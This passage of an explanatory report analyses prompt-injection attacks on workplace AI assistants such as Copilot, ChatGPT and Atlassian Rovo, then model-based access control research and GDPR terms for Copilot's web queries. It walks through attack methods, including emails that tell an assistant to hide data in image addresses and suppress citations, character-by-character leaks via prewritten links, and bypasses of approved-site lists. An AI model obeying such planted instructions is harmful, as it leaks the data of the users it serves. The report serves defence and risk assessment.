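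Security specialists call a program in this position a confused deputy. The attacker tricks it into using access that the attacker lacks. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable".

### EchoLeak

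In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built a working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from public accounts in *EchoLeak*, but did not reproduce it themselves.

The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material. The model follows the email's instructions to put sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser tries to load the image, it sends those details to the attacker's server. The employee sees at most a broken image. The email also instructs Copilot not to mention it, so no citation reveals the attack.

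Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. The attack works only if the employee asks Copilot something that brings up the email.

Microsoft had three defences against such an attack:

| Defence | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection filter | Block incoming text that looks like instructions to Copilot | The email read like a request to a human colleague |
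| Link filter | Remove outside links from answers | It missed a less common way of writing a link |
| List of approved sites | Stop the browser from loading pictures from unknown servers | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch outside addresses on request |

Only the injection filter relied on a model's judgement of a text's purpose. The other two defences were fixed rules, which people who want to restrict the assistant's use of the web prefer. Both rules failed because they didn't cover every route by which data could leak, so a company that relies on fixed rules still has to check which routes each one misses.

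The outsider gained the employee's access, which Reddy and Gujral describe as "full privilege escalation". But Copilot used only what the employee could already read, and the employee gained no new access.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Security published the flaw a month later. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft now removes the troublesome link format and embedded images from outside content.

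Reddy and Gujral also rate eight possible defences, based on reasoning rather than tests. They refer to "our tests" but state in their limitations section that they ran no experiments. The ratings are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak would fail if Copilot never used emails from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects, yet in their table they rate a similar measure as failing against the zero-click leak.

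### SearchLeak

The June 2026 flaw that let data leak through Bing affected Copilot Enterprise Search, a version of Copilot for searching company mail, meetings and files. In *SearchLeak*, Taler (2026) explains how he and his colleagues at Varonis found it.

A web link can open Copilot Enterprise Search with a query already filled in. Microsoft intended this for searches, but Copilot also followed any instructions in the link. An attacker could therefore write a link that told Copilot to search the victim's mailbox and put what it found in the address of a picture. Copilot ran the search after one click, without the victim typing anything.

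Several defences should have stopped this. Filters that check links for suspicious sites allowed the link because it led to a genuine Microsoft address. Microsoft also converted any web code in Copilot's answer into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the picture before the conversion took place.

The last defence was again a list of approved sites. It blocked the browser from contacting the attacker's server but allowed Bing, whose image search fetches a picture from an address someone gives it. The browser sent the request to Bing, and Bing passed the stolen text to the attacker's server.

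In the demonstration, the attacker's server received an email subject line containing a security code. Taler says the same method could have exposed calendars, files in SharePoint and OneDrive, and anything else the victim could search. He also warns of account takeover, which is plausible if a stolen code is still valid, though an attacker would usually also need a password or a reset request.

Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its servers and rated it critical, but the flaw scored only 6.5 out of 10 on the industry's standard severity scale, compared with 9.3 for EchoLeak, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. The score was lower because SearchLeak required the user to click a link. Many employees would click a link to a Microsoft site, so the difference in practice may be smaller than the difference in scores.

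### A shared document and a font

Another Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-24299, could be exploited through a shared Word document. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post by security researcher Johann Rehberger on Embrace The Red, describes a demonstration in which the victim opens the document and types only a greeting to Copilot. Hidden text in the document makes Copilot find one of the victim's emails and show a small web page beside the chat. The page loads a font from the researcher's server, using an address that contains the text of the email.

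Microsoft had anticipated part of this. Copilot removed ordinary images from such pages and allowed other pictures only from a list of approved sites, but its restrictions on fonts were looser. Copilot also normally showed the page's code until the user chose to see the preview, but the hidden text got around this with an instruction to open the preview.

In a related attack, a document planted an instruction in Copilot's long-term memory, so the attack lasted beyond one conversation. Whenever the victim later pasted a password or code into Copilot, the secret leaked. Removing the document would not have helped, because the instruction was already in memory. According to Microsoft's documentation as of April 2026, changes to this memory did not appear in its audit records, so a security team would have struggled to find the cause.

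Microsoft fixed the memory attack in December 2025. It fixed the leak through fonts on 5 March 2026, 20 weeks after Rehberger's first report.

### Other workplace assistants

Researchers have found similar flaws in Google's, OpenAI's and Atlassian's assistants, and in the email program Superhuman. The table covers six of them.

| Case | Entry | Reach | Exit | What the victim does | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
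| GeminiJack (Gemini Enterprise) | Shared document, email or invitation | Connected Google Workspace data | Picture in the answer | Runs an ordinary search | Google fixed it |
| ShadowLeak (ChatGPT) | Email | Connected Gmail account | Address opened by OpenAI's servers | Asks for an ordinary task involving email | OpenAI fixed it |
| ZombieAgent (ChatGPT) | Email or shared file | Connected apps, chats and memory | Addresses opened by OpenAI's servers | Asks about email or uploads the file | OpenAI fixed it in December 2025 |
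| Superhuman AI | Email | Mailbox | Picture request to a Google site | Asks for a summary of recent mail | Superhuman fixed it |
| RovoBlast (Atlassian Rovo) | Link | Atlassian data and connected apps | Picture request | Clicks once | Atlassian fixed it in July 2026 |
| Rovo file attack | Uploaded file | Atlassian data and connected apps | Address opened by Rovo | Uploads the file and makes an ordinary request | None confirmed by 8 August 2026 |

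GeminiJack resembles EchoLeak, but Google did more than improve a filter to fix it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that Google changed how Gemini Enterprise works with its search and indexing systems and separated it from another product, Vertex AI Search.

ShadowLeak was harder for a customer to see because OpenAI's own servers sent the data out, so the theft didn't pass through the customer's network, according to Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025). Its discoverers called such attacks "nearly impossible to detect" for a ChatGPT business customer, The Record reported. In their example, the hostile email has the subject "Restructuring Package – Action Items", which an employee would surely notice and might ask ChatGPT to summarise.

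OpenAI tried to prevent leaks through web addresses by stopping ChatGPT from altering any address it opened. Radware's *ZombieAgent* shows why this wasn't enough. The researchers supplied a set of prewritten addresses, each standing for one character, and had ChatGPT open the ones that spelled out the data. ChatGPT didn't alter any of the addresses, but the sequence in which it opened them revealed the data.

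Only one of the two Rovo attacks has a confirmed fix. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes an attack much like SearchLeak, in which a link filled in Rovo's prompt. Atlassian fixed it on 8 July. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack that starts with a file and says it still worked on 5 August, more than two months after the researchers reported it. PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click, but The Hacker News (2026) points out that the victim still has to give Rovo the file and make a request.

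PromptArmor found that the attack worked even when an administrator had switched off web search for the whole organisation. The setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but not from opening web addresses. The Hacker News found no independent reproduction of this result. Even so, any company that has turned off web search should check whether its assistant can still open links.

### CoSnitch, a consumer case

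Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes flaws in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. One click on a link could make the assistant read the victim's connected email, files or calendar and send the contents to an outside server. Separately, a hostile web page could plant instructions in the assistant's memory when a user asked for a summary. Microsoft released fixes in August 2026, eight months after Varonis reported the flaws. Varonis saw no sign of real attacks.

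This attack, which Varonis presents as a threat to enterprises, isn't evidence that the same method worked in Microsoft 365 Copilot. It matters to a company mainly if employees connect work accounts to personal assistants, where the company's settings may not apply.

### Approved sites and stored web pages

Lists of approved sites failed in EchoLeak, SearchLeak and Superhuman for the same reason. Each list approved a whole site because the supplier trusted its owner, but the attacker needed only one feature of that site that would store data or pass it on. Superhuman allowed pictures from a Google address that also hosts Google Forms. A form there can store whatever text arrives in a request, so an attacker could collect the stolen emails in their own form (Willison, 2026).

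Such lists are also hard to maintain. Embrace The Red found that Copilot's list varied between Microsoft's applications and included test sites, and that individual employees seemed to have added some of the entries. Microsoft controls these lists, which set where the browser may load content from. A customer's blocklist for Copilot's web search is a separate setting and would not have closed these routes.

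OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes leaks through web addresses, which the company guards against with another kind of list. According to Gend's *AI agent link safety*, ChatGPT now opens an address automatically only if it is already in an independent index of public pages. An address containing the Fabrikam valuation would not be in the index, so ChatGPT might warn Ana instead.

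This is a much better test than whether a site is respectable, but data could still leak slowly. If an attacker had several pages in the index, the assistant's choice of page could reveal data, as it did in ZombieAgent. With one page for each of 26 letters and 10 digits, each request reveals one character. Leaking a page of 3,000 characters would take about 3,000 requests, which somebody might notice, but a six-digit security code would take only six. Embrace The Red says the method limits large leaks and is "not a 100% fix".

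In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages, so a site's owner learns nothing from which page it chooses. Private data could still leak through connected apps.

### What the four positions would have changed

Permission inheritance didn't prevent any of these attacks, but it did limit the damage. No demonstration reached a file that the victim couldn't open. This limit protects a company well when the victim is a new employee with access to very little, but an attacker who targets the head of finance can still take a great deal.

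Correcting access would have reduced the damage further. If HR restricted its site, an attack through Brenda's account couldn't reach the restructuring plan. An attack through Ana's account could still reach the valuation, because she needs access to it. Correcting access also does little to protect email, which supplied the stolen data in several of these demonstrations, because victims are entitled to read their own mailboxes. A working DLP rule that keeps Copilot from processing confidential files would help more here, since Copilot can't put text it hasn't read into a picture's address.

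Restricting the assistant's access to the web or to outside emails would have stopped some attacks. Turning off web search should have stopped ShadowLeak, which needed ChatGPT to have both Gmail and web browsing. It would probably not have stopped EchoLeak or SearchLeak, because the victim's browser sent the data while displaying the answer. Varonis notes that the assistant in SearchLeak had no internet access. Microsoft's newer rule against processing outsiders' emails would have kept EchoLeak's message away from Copilot, but SearchLeak didn't need a message in the mailbox.

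A more reliable restriction would cover everything that can send a request, including pictures, fonts and link previews. Lockdown Mode comes closer to this than a switch for web search does. Microsoft has to do much of this work for Copilot, because customers can't change the program that displays the answers.

Information-flow control could in principle have stopped all of these leaks, even with the web connected. Once the assistant has read Ana's valuation, a system such as FIDES or CaMeL should refuse to send anything based on it to a stranger's server, even if the request looks harmless. But the system has to treat displaying a picture as sending data. If it checks only the assistant's tools, it might approve an answer that contains a picture, and the browser could then leak the valuation by loading that picture.

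SearchLeak and RovoBlast also expose a weakness in how such systems label prompts. Both attacks put the attacker's words where the user normally types, and FIDES usually trusts the user's message. The relaxed rule that Kolluri and colleagues describe, which lets a system send private data out if the decision to do so is trusted, might therefore have allowed the leak. The stricter rule would still have blocked it, because the attacker had no right to read the mailbox. Developers could also mark any prompt that comes from a link as untrusted. These conclusions are based on the design of FIDES and CaMeL, since nobody appears to have tested either against these attacks.

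### Filters and layered defences

Suppliers respond to prompt injection by adding layers of protection. OpenAI says training and other safeguards should stop most attacks, and a mechanism called Safe Url deals with those that still mislead the agent. Safe Url tries to detect when the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to try another approach.

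This design is sensible because it assumes some injections will succeed. Asking for confirmation is the weaker part, because people who see many requests tend to approve them without reading. Blocking avoids that problem but will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

The arithmetic of layers can also mislead. If three layers each let through 10% of attacks, and their failures are independent, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three:

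0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

The researchers who discovered EchoLeak studied each layer of defense and designed a single attack to pass them all, rather than sending thousands of random emails and hoping one would work. An attacker who can do that may have a close to 100% chance of success until the supplier repairs a layer. Layers still help because they make attacks harder to build, and the supplier needs to repair only one of them to stop the attack.

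An injection filter can recognise a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker can express the same demand in many other ways. The EchoLeak email was worded to avoid sounding like an instruction to a machine. A stricter filter would catch more of these emails but also block more genuine ones, since colleagues ask each other to compile project files every day.

Google's Gemini Enterprise includes a screening system called Model Armor, which inspects prompts and responses for injections and sensitive data and blocks what it finds by default. The AI Agent Index's *Gemini Enterprise* found no third-party testing of the product, so a buyer has little outside evidence of how well the screening works.

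### Demonstrations and real attacks

The cases above are researchers' demonstrations, and in all except the Rovo file attack, the supplier fixed the flaw before or on the day of publication. Reports on EchoLeak, SearchLeak and CoSnitch all say there is no evidence of malicious use, and neither Rovo disclosure mentions any.

Microsoft said there was no evidence that SearchLeak had been used maliciously, The Next Web reported. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data*, however, describes it as "patched after being exploited" and counts the harm as real. The OECD's site marks that text as AI-generated. The entry seems to present a demonstration as an actual theft.

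The lack of known attacks is only moderately reassuring. A customer would have had trouble detecting ShadowLeak, and Copilot's memory changes left no audit records. Suppliers can see more of the traffic than their customers can, so their statements carry some weight, but they also have reasons to describe their products as safe. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools to attack AI agents in this way.

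These cases also don't show which assistant is safest. Researchers concentrate on widely used products, and some suppliers pay for reports of flaws. The person who found Atlassian's flaw earned $6,000. Copilot appears often partly because many people look for flaws in it, and the absence of Glean and Perplexity from these examples doesn't show that they are safer. Varonis, Radware and PromptArmor sell security products or services, which gives them a reason to publish alarming findings, but the suppliers' fixes confirm that most of the flaws existed.

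### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

Current official advice is that companies should not expect a complete fix. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a website form. Developers can stop SQL injection by making the database treat whatever a visitor types as data, not as commands. A language model does not separate commands from data, and neither training nor markers can create that separation.

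He therefore concludes that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection. He advises companies to distrust any product that claims to "stop" it and to limit what the system can do when an attack succeeds. If a company can't accept the remaining risk, he says, the task may not suit a language model. He also recommends a rule from a discussion involving Willison, that a model processing an outsider's content should have only the privileges the company would give that outsider. Under this rule, Copilot could summarise a stranger's email for Ana, but not while the valuation is open in the same session.

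The NCSC repeated part of this advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models acted in unintended ways. According to Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, it told organisations not to rely only on a model's built-in safeguards, and to block an agent's network connections by default where possible, allowing only those it needs. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice. The Copilot case involving Bing suggests that approved connections will need as much scrutiny as blocked ones.

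Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States go further in their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026). They advise organisations to use AI agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. The guidance covers systems that plan and act with little supervision, so it may not apply to an assistant that only answers Ana's questions. It would apply to one that works through her inbox on its own, and a company that followed it strictly would not let that assistant open the Fabrikam valuation.

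## Can a language model enforce access rules itself?

A company's permissions usually apply to whole files, but one file can mix secrets with facts that anyone may know. A restructuring plan might list the people losing their jobs and also give the date of an office move. If HR restricts the file, the assistant can't use it to tell other employees when the office is moving, but opening the file would also let them see who is losing their job.

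Some researchers want the language model to judge what it may tell each user. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PERMIT* that ordinary access control determines whether a text reaches the model but does little to control how the model then uses it.

Bhatt and colleagues take the opposite view, that defences which work only with some probability are not enough. In one of their examples, an outsider's email contains a hidden request to look up a project's revenue and propose a meeting on the date that matches the number. The assistant finds revenue of $7 million and suggests meeting on 7 May. A model checking the draft for confidential figures could easily miss this.

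Fixed rules also fail, as they did in early 2026 when Copilot summarised confidential emails. But engineers can usually reproduce and fix a coding error, which is harder to do with a model's errors of judgement.

### Two kinds of mistake

A model that judges access can disclose something it should withhold, or refuse something the user is entitled to. Suppose a company's employees make 100,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are for information they may not have. If the model wrongly grants 1% of those, the company has ten wrongful disclosures a day:

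1,000 × 0.01 = 10.

Overall accuracy doesn't show how many wrongful disclosures a model makes. If 1,000 of 100,000 requests are forbidden, a model that approves everything is 99% accurate but makes 1,000 wrongful disclosures. A model that blocks every forbidden request but also refuses 1,000 legitimate ones has the same accuracy and makes no wrongful disclosures.

A low miss rate also gives less protection against someone who keeps trying. If each new wording independently has a 1% chance of success, a person who tries 100 wordings has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

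### ARBITER's filters

Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025), in *ARBITER*, describe a system in which administrators define roles in plain language and a small model, run on the company's own computers, applies them:

1. The model reads the question, works out which roles might properly ask it, and blocks it if the user's role is not among them.
2. The system adds the role to the search, which makes suitable documents more likely to appear.
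3. The model writes an answer.
4. A separate model checks that the retrieved text supports the answer.
5. The first model reads the answer and blocks it if it contains something the role should not see.

The researchers had no real company files to test with, so they used 603 spells from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*. A wizard may ask about Fireball, for example, but not about the healing spell Cure Wounds. The correct response was to block 261 of the 389 test questions and allow the other 128.

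The best version was 85% accurate, with an F1 score of 89%. F1 combines precision, the share of refusals that were correct (87%), with recall, the share of forbidden questions that the system refused (91%). These figures imply that it let through about 9% of the forbidden questions and refused about 28% of the permitted ones. At that rate, 1,000 forbidden requests a day would lead to about 90 disclosures. The F1 score makes the system look better than these error rates do, partly because most of the test questions were forbidden. A filter that refused every question would have had an F1 score of 80%.

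An ordinary filter that matched the user's role against each spell's tags did better, letting through about 2% of the forbidden questions and refusing about 25% of the permitted ones. Some of its leaks occurred because the model had learned the game's rules in training. A model would not normally have been trained on an unpublished restructuring plan, so the filter might leak less in a company. The researchers did not test whether users could trick either system.

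### Longer and interacting rules

Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, gave models a question and the user's permissions, and asked them to write a database query or reply "Access Denied". With GPT-4o-mini in both roles, adding a second model to check the query raised the F1 score for refusals from 0.80 to 0.88. But on a harder set of databases, the same setup scored 0.90 with short policies and only 0.69 with long ones.

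OrgAccess, a 2025 benchmark that Klisura and colleagues also used, tests whether models can apply access rules that interact. The model is given a user's permissions and a request, and chooses full access, partial access or rejection. GPT-4.1's F1 scores for the three decisions ranged from 0.72 to 0.86 when one permission applied, but fell to between 0.25 and 0.27 when five did.

The scores with five permissions are suspiciously low, and the answer key may be partly responsible for this. Ten smaller models were right only 13% to 22% of the time, while guessing among three equally common answers would be right a third of the time. One of these models, Mistral Small 3.1, had generated most of the questions and answers, but its answers matched the corrected answer key in only 22% of these cases.

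### A newer model as the judge

Newer models can do much better. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models that review requests before an AI agent acts on them. The test used 1,215 requests governed by formal policies, and the correct answers came from the software that normally enforces those policies.

| Reviewer | Forbidden requests approved, of 448 | Permitted requests approved, of 767 |
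|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 12 | 588 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, then Safeguard | 0 | 586 |

Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one request, letting Bob view a folder because he owned a document inside it. One mistake in 448 would mean about two disclosures a day if the system received 1,000 forbidden requests daily, although the sample is too small to rule out ten a day. Adding Safeguard as a second reviewer prevented that mistake but also led to 171 more legitimate requests being rejected.

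A malfunctioning reviewer can also look safe if the only measure is how many actions were blocked. In a separate test, Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a structured report, and it gave no usable decision on 117 to 124 of 160 requests. The system blocked the action each time.

That test used permissions written in ordinary language. For example, an agent may issue a refund while a delegation is active, but not after someone withdraws it. Qwen3.5-27B, with step-by-step reasoning turned on, and Safeguard both matched the human experts on all 160 cases. This is the best evidence for using a model as a judge, because file permissions don't capture conditions like these. But only 80 of the cases were forbidden, so a true miss rate of 3% is still plausible. In three runs with reasoning turned off, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one, zero and two forbidden requests.

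### Building permissions into the model

Three other methods from 2026 change how the model itself works. Two alter its activations, the numbers that represent text inside the model as it runs.

In Permit, the model receives a medical record, a question and one of four permission levels. Sun and colleagues leave the original model unchanged and train a small addition that shifts the model's activations according to the level. At the lowest level, the model reveals only that the patient had a health-related visit. Higher levels add the patient's age and symptoms, then the name, and finally the phone number and address.

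An answer counts as a leak if it contains text from a forbidden field. Leakage was 0.0% with one model and 2.5% with another, compared with 9.0% and 42.2% when the rules were only in the prompt. When the researchers prompted the first model to ignore the rules or treat the user as an administrator, it leaked in 1.0% of cases.

Each permission level had only about 300 test questions, so even a level with no observed leaks could have a true leak rate of 1%. The text matching could also miss a paraphrase or a disguised figure like the one in the 7 May example. Since these records already have separate fields for names and phone numbers, ordinary software could remove the forbidden fields before the model reads them. Permit would be more useful for reports in continuous prose, which the researchers did not test. They describe it as an addition to existing access control, not a replacement.

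*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires no training. The researchers run sample questions for each of five departments through the model and average the activations to get an "anchor" for each department. When an employee asks a question, software measures how far the model's activations are from the anchor for that employee's department. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, it refuses. In between, the software pushes the activations towards the permitted anchor and away from the others.

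The test used invented company questions. The violation rate, which measures how often restricted terms appear in the answers, was 0.5% to 0.9% across three models. This rate is not the share of questions that led to a leak, so a company can't multiply it by its number of daily questions to predict daily disclosures.

When users pretended to have another role, 8% to 10% of attacks succeeded, compared with 28% to 31% when the rules were only in the prompt. At a 10% success rate, an attacker who made seven independent attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. The tests covered single questions, so they don't show what someone could extract over a longer conversation.

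*Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the model permission labels for the user and for any documents or tools involved. It trains the model to write out, before answering or refusing, which permissions the request needs, which ones the user has, and whether they match.

Li and colleagues trained the models to begin refusals with "Sorry" and counted an attack as successful if the reply didn't contain that word. A reply that apologised and then revealed the secret would have counted as a failed attack. The attacks included standard tricks for bypassing restrictions, persuasive arguments written by GPT-4o, and prompts that another model rewrote after each failure. Against the two larger models, no type of attack succeeded more than 0.27% of the time. The smallest model failed on up to 9% of questions from users with no permissions, and on 6.5% even without an attack.

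For labelled files, this method trains a model to check whether the user has every required permission, which ordinary code does more reliably. The method is more useful for facts the model learned in training, because there is no file to withhold. The model then has to recognise which permission a question needs, and code that only compares labels can't do that.

### Letting ordinary code decide first

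A company can combine the two approaches. Ordinary code first limits the search to files the user may open, and the model then decides whether to withhold anything further. If *A* is the set of passages the code allows and *M* is the set the model approves, the user can get only

A ∩ M.

This can never include more than *A*. Even if Brenda deceives the model, she gets only what permission inheritance would have given her. The guarantee doesn't cover anything the model learned from restricted files in training, and it doesn't stop the assistant from sending permitted material to an outsider.

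Klisura and colleagues also favour combining a model with fixed enforcement. In their database setting, a company could run the model's query under the employee's own account, so the database rejects any query for a forbidden table.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar division to an agent's tools. It combines fixed limits for each role with a model trained to predict the fewest permissions a task needs. It also weights mistakes by risk, so granting an unnecessary high-risk permission counts three times as much as granting an unnecessary low-risk one. This measure is more useful to a company than overall accuracy, which counts exposing a salary file and exposing a canteen menu as equal mistakes.

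The extra check by a model might catch some overshared files, but its value depends on how often it refuses legitimate requests. Suppose that in one day, 100 requests draw on files that HR opened to everyone by mistake, and 10,000 draw on files that employees should be able to use. Code alone would allow all 10,100. A model with ARBITER's error rates would stop 91 of the 100 but also refuse about 2,800 legitimate requests, too many for most companies to tolerate. A model with Qwen3.5-27B's error rates on formal policies would stop nearly all 100 and refuse about 130 legitimate requests.

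The second result would be very useful, but it depends on the model knowing the right policy, as it did in the tests by Jing and colleagues. If HR has mistakenly opened the restructuring plan, the recorded permissions allow Brenda to read it. The model would have to infer from the contents that HR did not intend this, and none of these experiments measured how well models do that. HR could write a separate rule about who may see the names of people losing their jobs, but anyone who remembered to write that rule would probably also correct the file's permissions.

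### Evidence needed to rely on the model alone

A company that relied on the model alone would need much larger tests than those of Jing and colleagues, whose larger test had 448 forbidden requests. If a model makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. Suppose a company with 1,000 forbidden requests a day will accept one wrongful disclosure a year. It needs a miss rate below one in 365,000, so it would have to run about 1.1 million forbidden test requests without a failure.

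The tests would also have to use documents like the company's own, include long conversations, and let attackers change their approach after each refusal. People would need to check samples of the answers for paraphrased or disguised secrets. Jing and colleagues recommend choosing a set of legitimate requests in advance that must keep working after any change, so that a company can't make its model look safer by having it refuse more. The company would have to repeat all this whenever its supplier changed the model.

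Even if a model passed, that would be a poor reason to remove the file check, which already exists and takes few resources to run. Relying on the model makes more sense when a single file mixes secret and harmless facts, because file permissions can't separate them. The alternatives are to withhold the whole file or have a person remove the secrets. People make mistakes too, so the company should compare their error rate with the model's. In Brenda's case, HR could avoid the problem by putting the date of the office move in a separate file.

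## Who is responsible for the data, where it is kept and who can check

Even if every permission is correct, a company still has to trust the assistant's provider, whose computers handle the questions, the retrieved passages and the answers. Some companies accept a contract that limits what the provider may do, backed by records they can check. Others believe some data should never reach an outside provider, because a customer can't inspect the provider's systems or take back confidential information after sending it.

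### Controllers and processors

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes two main roles for organisations that handle information about people. A controller decides why and how to use the information. A processor handles it for the controller and must follow the controller's instructions. A firm that prints another company's payslips is a processor, so it may not use the salary data for its own market study.

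When an employee asks Copilot to summarise a file, the employer is the controller and Microsoft is the processor. Denmark's public finance agency and state IT agency reached this view in an assessment for government bodies, *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (Økonomistyrelsen og Statens It, 2026). They treat the employee's prompt as the instruction to Microsoft.

Microsoft calls itself an "independent data controller" for the web queries Copilot sends to Bing. If a query contains personal data, the employer is therefore disclosing that data to another controller and needs a legal basis for doing so.

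One question can fall under both arrangements. When an employee asks Copilot for public information about their manager, Microsoft is a processor while Copilot looks up the manager's name and a controller once the name is sent to Bing. The table lists the terms that Microsoft's documentation gives for each part.

| | Prompt and answer | Web query |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's role | Processor | Controller |
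| Main terms | Data Protection Addendum and Product Terms | Microsoft Services Agreement and Privacy Statement; the Product Terms prevail in a conflict |
| EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to keep data in Europe | Applies, with exceptions | Does not apply |
| HIPAA, the US health privacy law | Supported if the customer configures Copilot properly | Does not apply |
| Use for training foundation models | No | No |

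A US hospital that lets staff use Copilot with patient records should therefore turn off web search for those staff, unless it has another way to keep patients' details out of web queries.

The Microsoft Services Agreement is also a contract between Microsoft and each user. The employer's protection for web queries comes mainly from the extra promises in the Product Terms.

### Microsoft's promises about web queries

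Microsoft's general Privacy Statement allows it to use personal data for advertising and for training its AI models, but the company promises tighter limits for Copilot's queries. It claims no rights in them beyond what it needs to provide the service. It says it treats them as the customer's confidential information and does not use them to improve Bing, build advertising profiles or train generative AI foundation models.

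The promises limit what Microsoft may do with a query, but Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It found no limit on where it may do so. They also found no mention of Bing's suppliers in Microsoft's official list of subprocessors (the firms a processor hires to help it). They therefore assume that Microsoft handles the queries worldwide and may involve any of its subcontractors.

The agencies also doubt that removing identifiers always makes a query anonymous. Technical data about the device and connection is sent with the query, and the agencies can't rule out that Microsoft could combine it with the licence and account records it already holds to work out where a user is. They don't claim that Microsoft does this.

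The GDPR protects only information about people. "Fabrikam financials" names a company, so Microsoft's role as controller or processor makes little difference to Ana's deal. Her employer relies on Microsoft's promise of confidentiality and could sue if Microsoft broke it. But it would first have to find out, and by then a rival bidder might already have acted.

Customers who build their own agents in Copilot Studio got the same promises only in February 2026, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Studio product terms update for Bing query data* (2026). Microsoft describes the change as an addition to the existing terms and mentions no change in its role as controller. The promises cover people who log in through Entra ID, so they apparently would not cover an agent that answers visitors to a public website who haven't logged in. Agents from other suppliers can have their own terms, which Microsoft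 advises customers to check.

Terms can also change. Microsoft's processing agreement stays fixed during a subscription, typically three years for a large customer, but new features can bring new terms. The Danish agencies saw Microsoft update its terms while they were writing their assessment. For work on citizens' cases, they rated the risk of a harmful change as high before safeguards and medium afterwards. Their main safeguard is a yearly schedule for reviewing the terms and functions, with someone clearly responsible for the reviews. A public body can also prepare an exit plan.

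According to a consultant's blog post, *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Anthropic has been a Microsoft subprocessor since January 2026, and the data it processes is outside the EU Data Boundary. This may affect prompts as well as web queries. A blog post is weak evidence for a contract term, so European customers should check Microsoft's current subprocessor list and their own settings.

### OpenAI's terms

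ChatGPT sends queries to Bing without the customer's identity, and it may also send structured data to specialised suppliers of information such as weather, sports results and share prices. OpenAI says ChatGPT for Healthcare workspaces use neither Bing nor those suppliers. OpenAI doesn't say on its help page what these workspaces search instead, so a hospital would need to ask.

The two arrangements have different weaknesses. With Copilot, the company that receives the query also holds the customer's account records. ChatGPT sends the text to a second company, although Bing shouldn't be able to tell which of OpenAI's customers asked. Microsoft lists six limits on what Bing may do with Copilot queries, while OpenAI's help page on search lists none. I would want OpenAI to state in writing what limits apply before relying on the lack of identifiers, since the words of a query can identify the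 sender.

Some customers also consider data residency, a supplier's commitment to store their data in a chosen region. OpenAI warned in September 2026 that not every app supported syncing in every region where ChatGPT offered residency. A German company could therefore have chosen European storage for its conversations and found that a particular source couldn't be synced there. The warning matters less since OpenAI announced the retirement of administrators' synced connectors in October, but customers of other suppliers that keep an index should still check whether each source can be synced in their chosen region.

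OpenAI says it does not train its models on Business, Enterprise or Edu workspace data by default.

### The Dutch assessments

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) when a use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people. Few companies could examine Microsoft's systems in depth themselves, so assessments by large public buyers are useful to everyone else.

SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions, published its first assessment of Copilot in December 2024. According to Computable, SURF found four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones, and advised its members against using the product. SLM Rijk, the Justice Ministry team that manages the government's dealings with Microsoft, reached a similarly negative view in *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024). In its advice to Dutch municipalities, *Notitie DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), IBD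 pointed out that Copilot stores prompts and answers, and said it was unclear how long Microsoft kept them.

Microsoft then made some changes and promised others. In September 2025, Privacy Company, the consultancy that carried out SURF's assessment, reported two medium risks and nine low ones in its *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025). SURF stopped advising against using Copilot and recommended caution instead, according to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*.

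The low ratings for the nine risks apply only if an institution takes the recommended measures, which include blocking access to Bing, writing clear rules on AI use and monitoring the quality of work done with Copilot.

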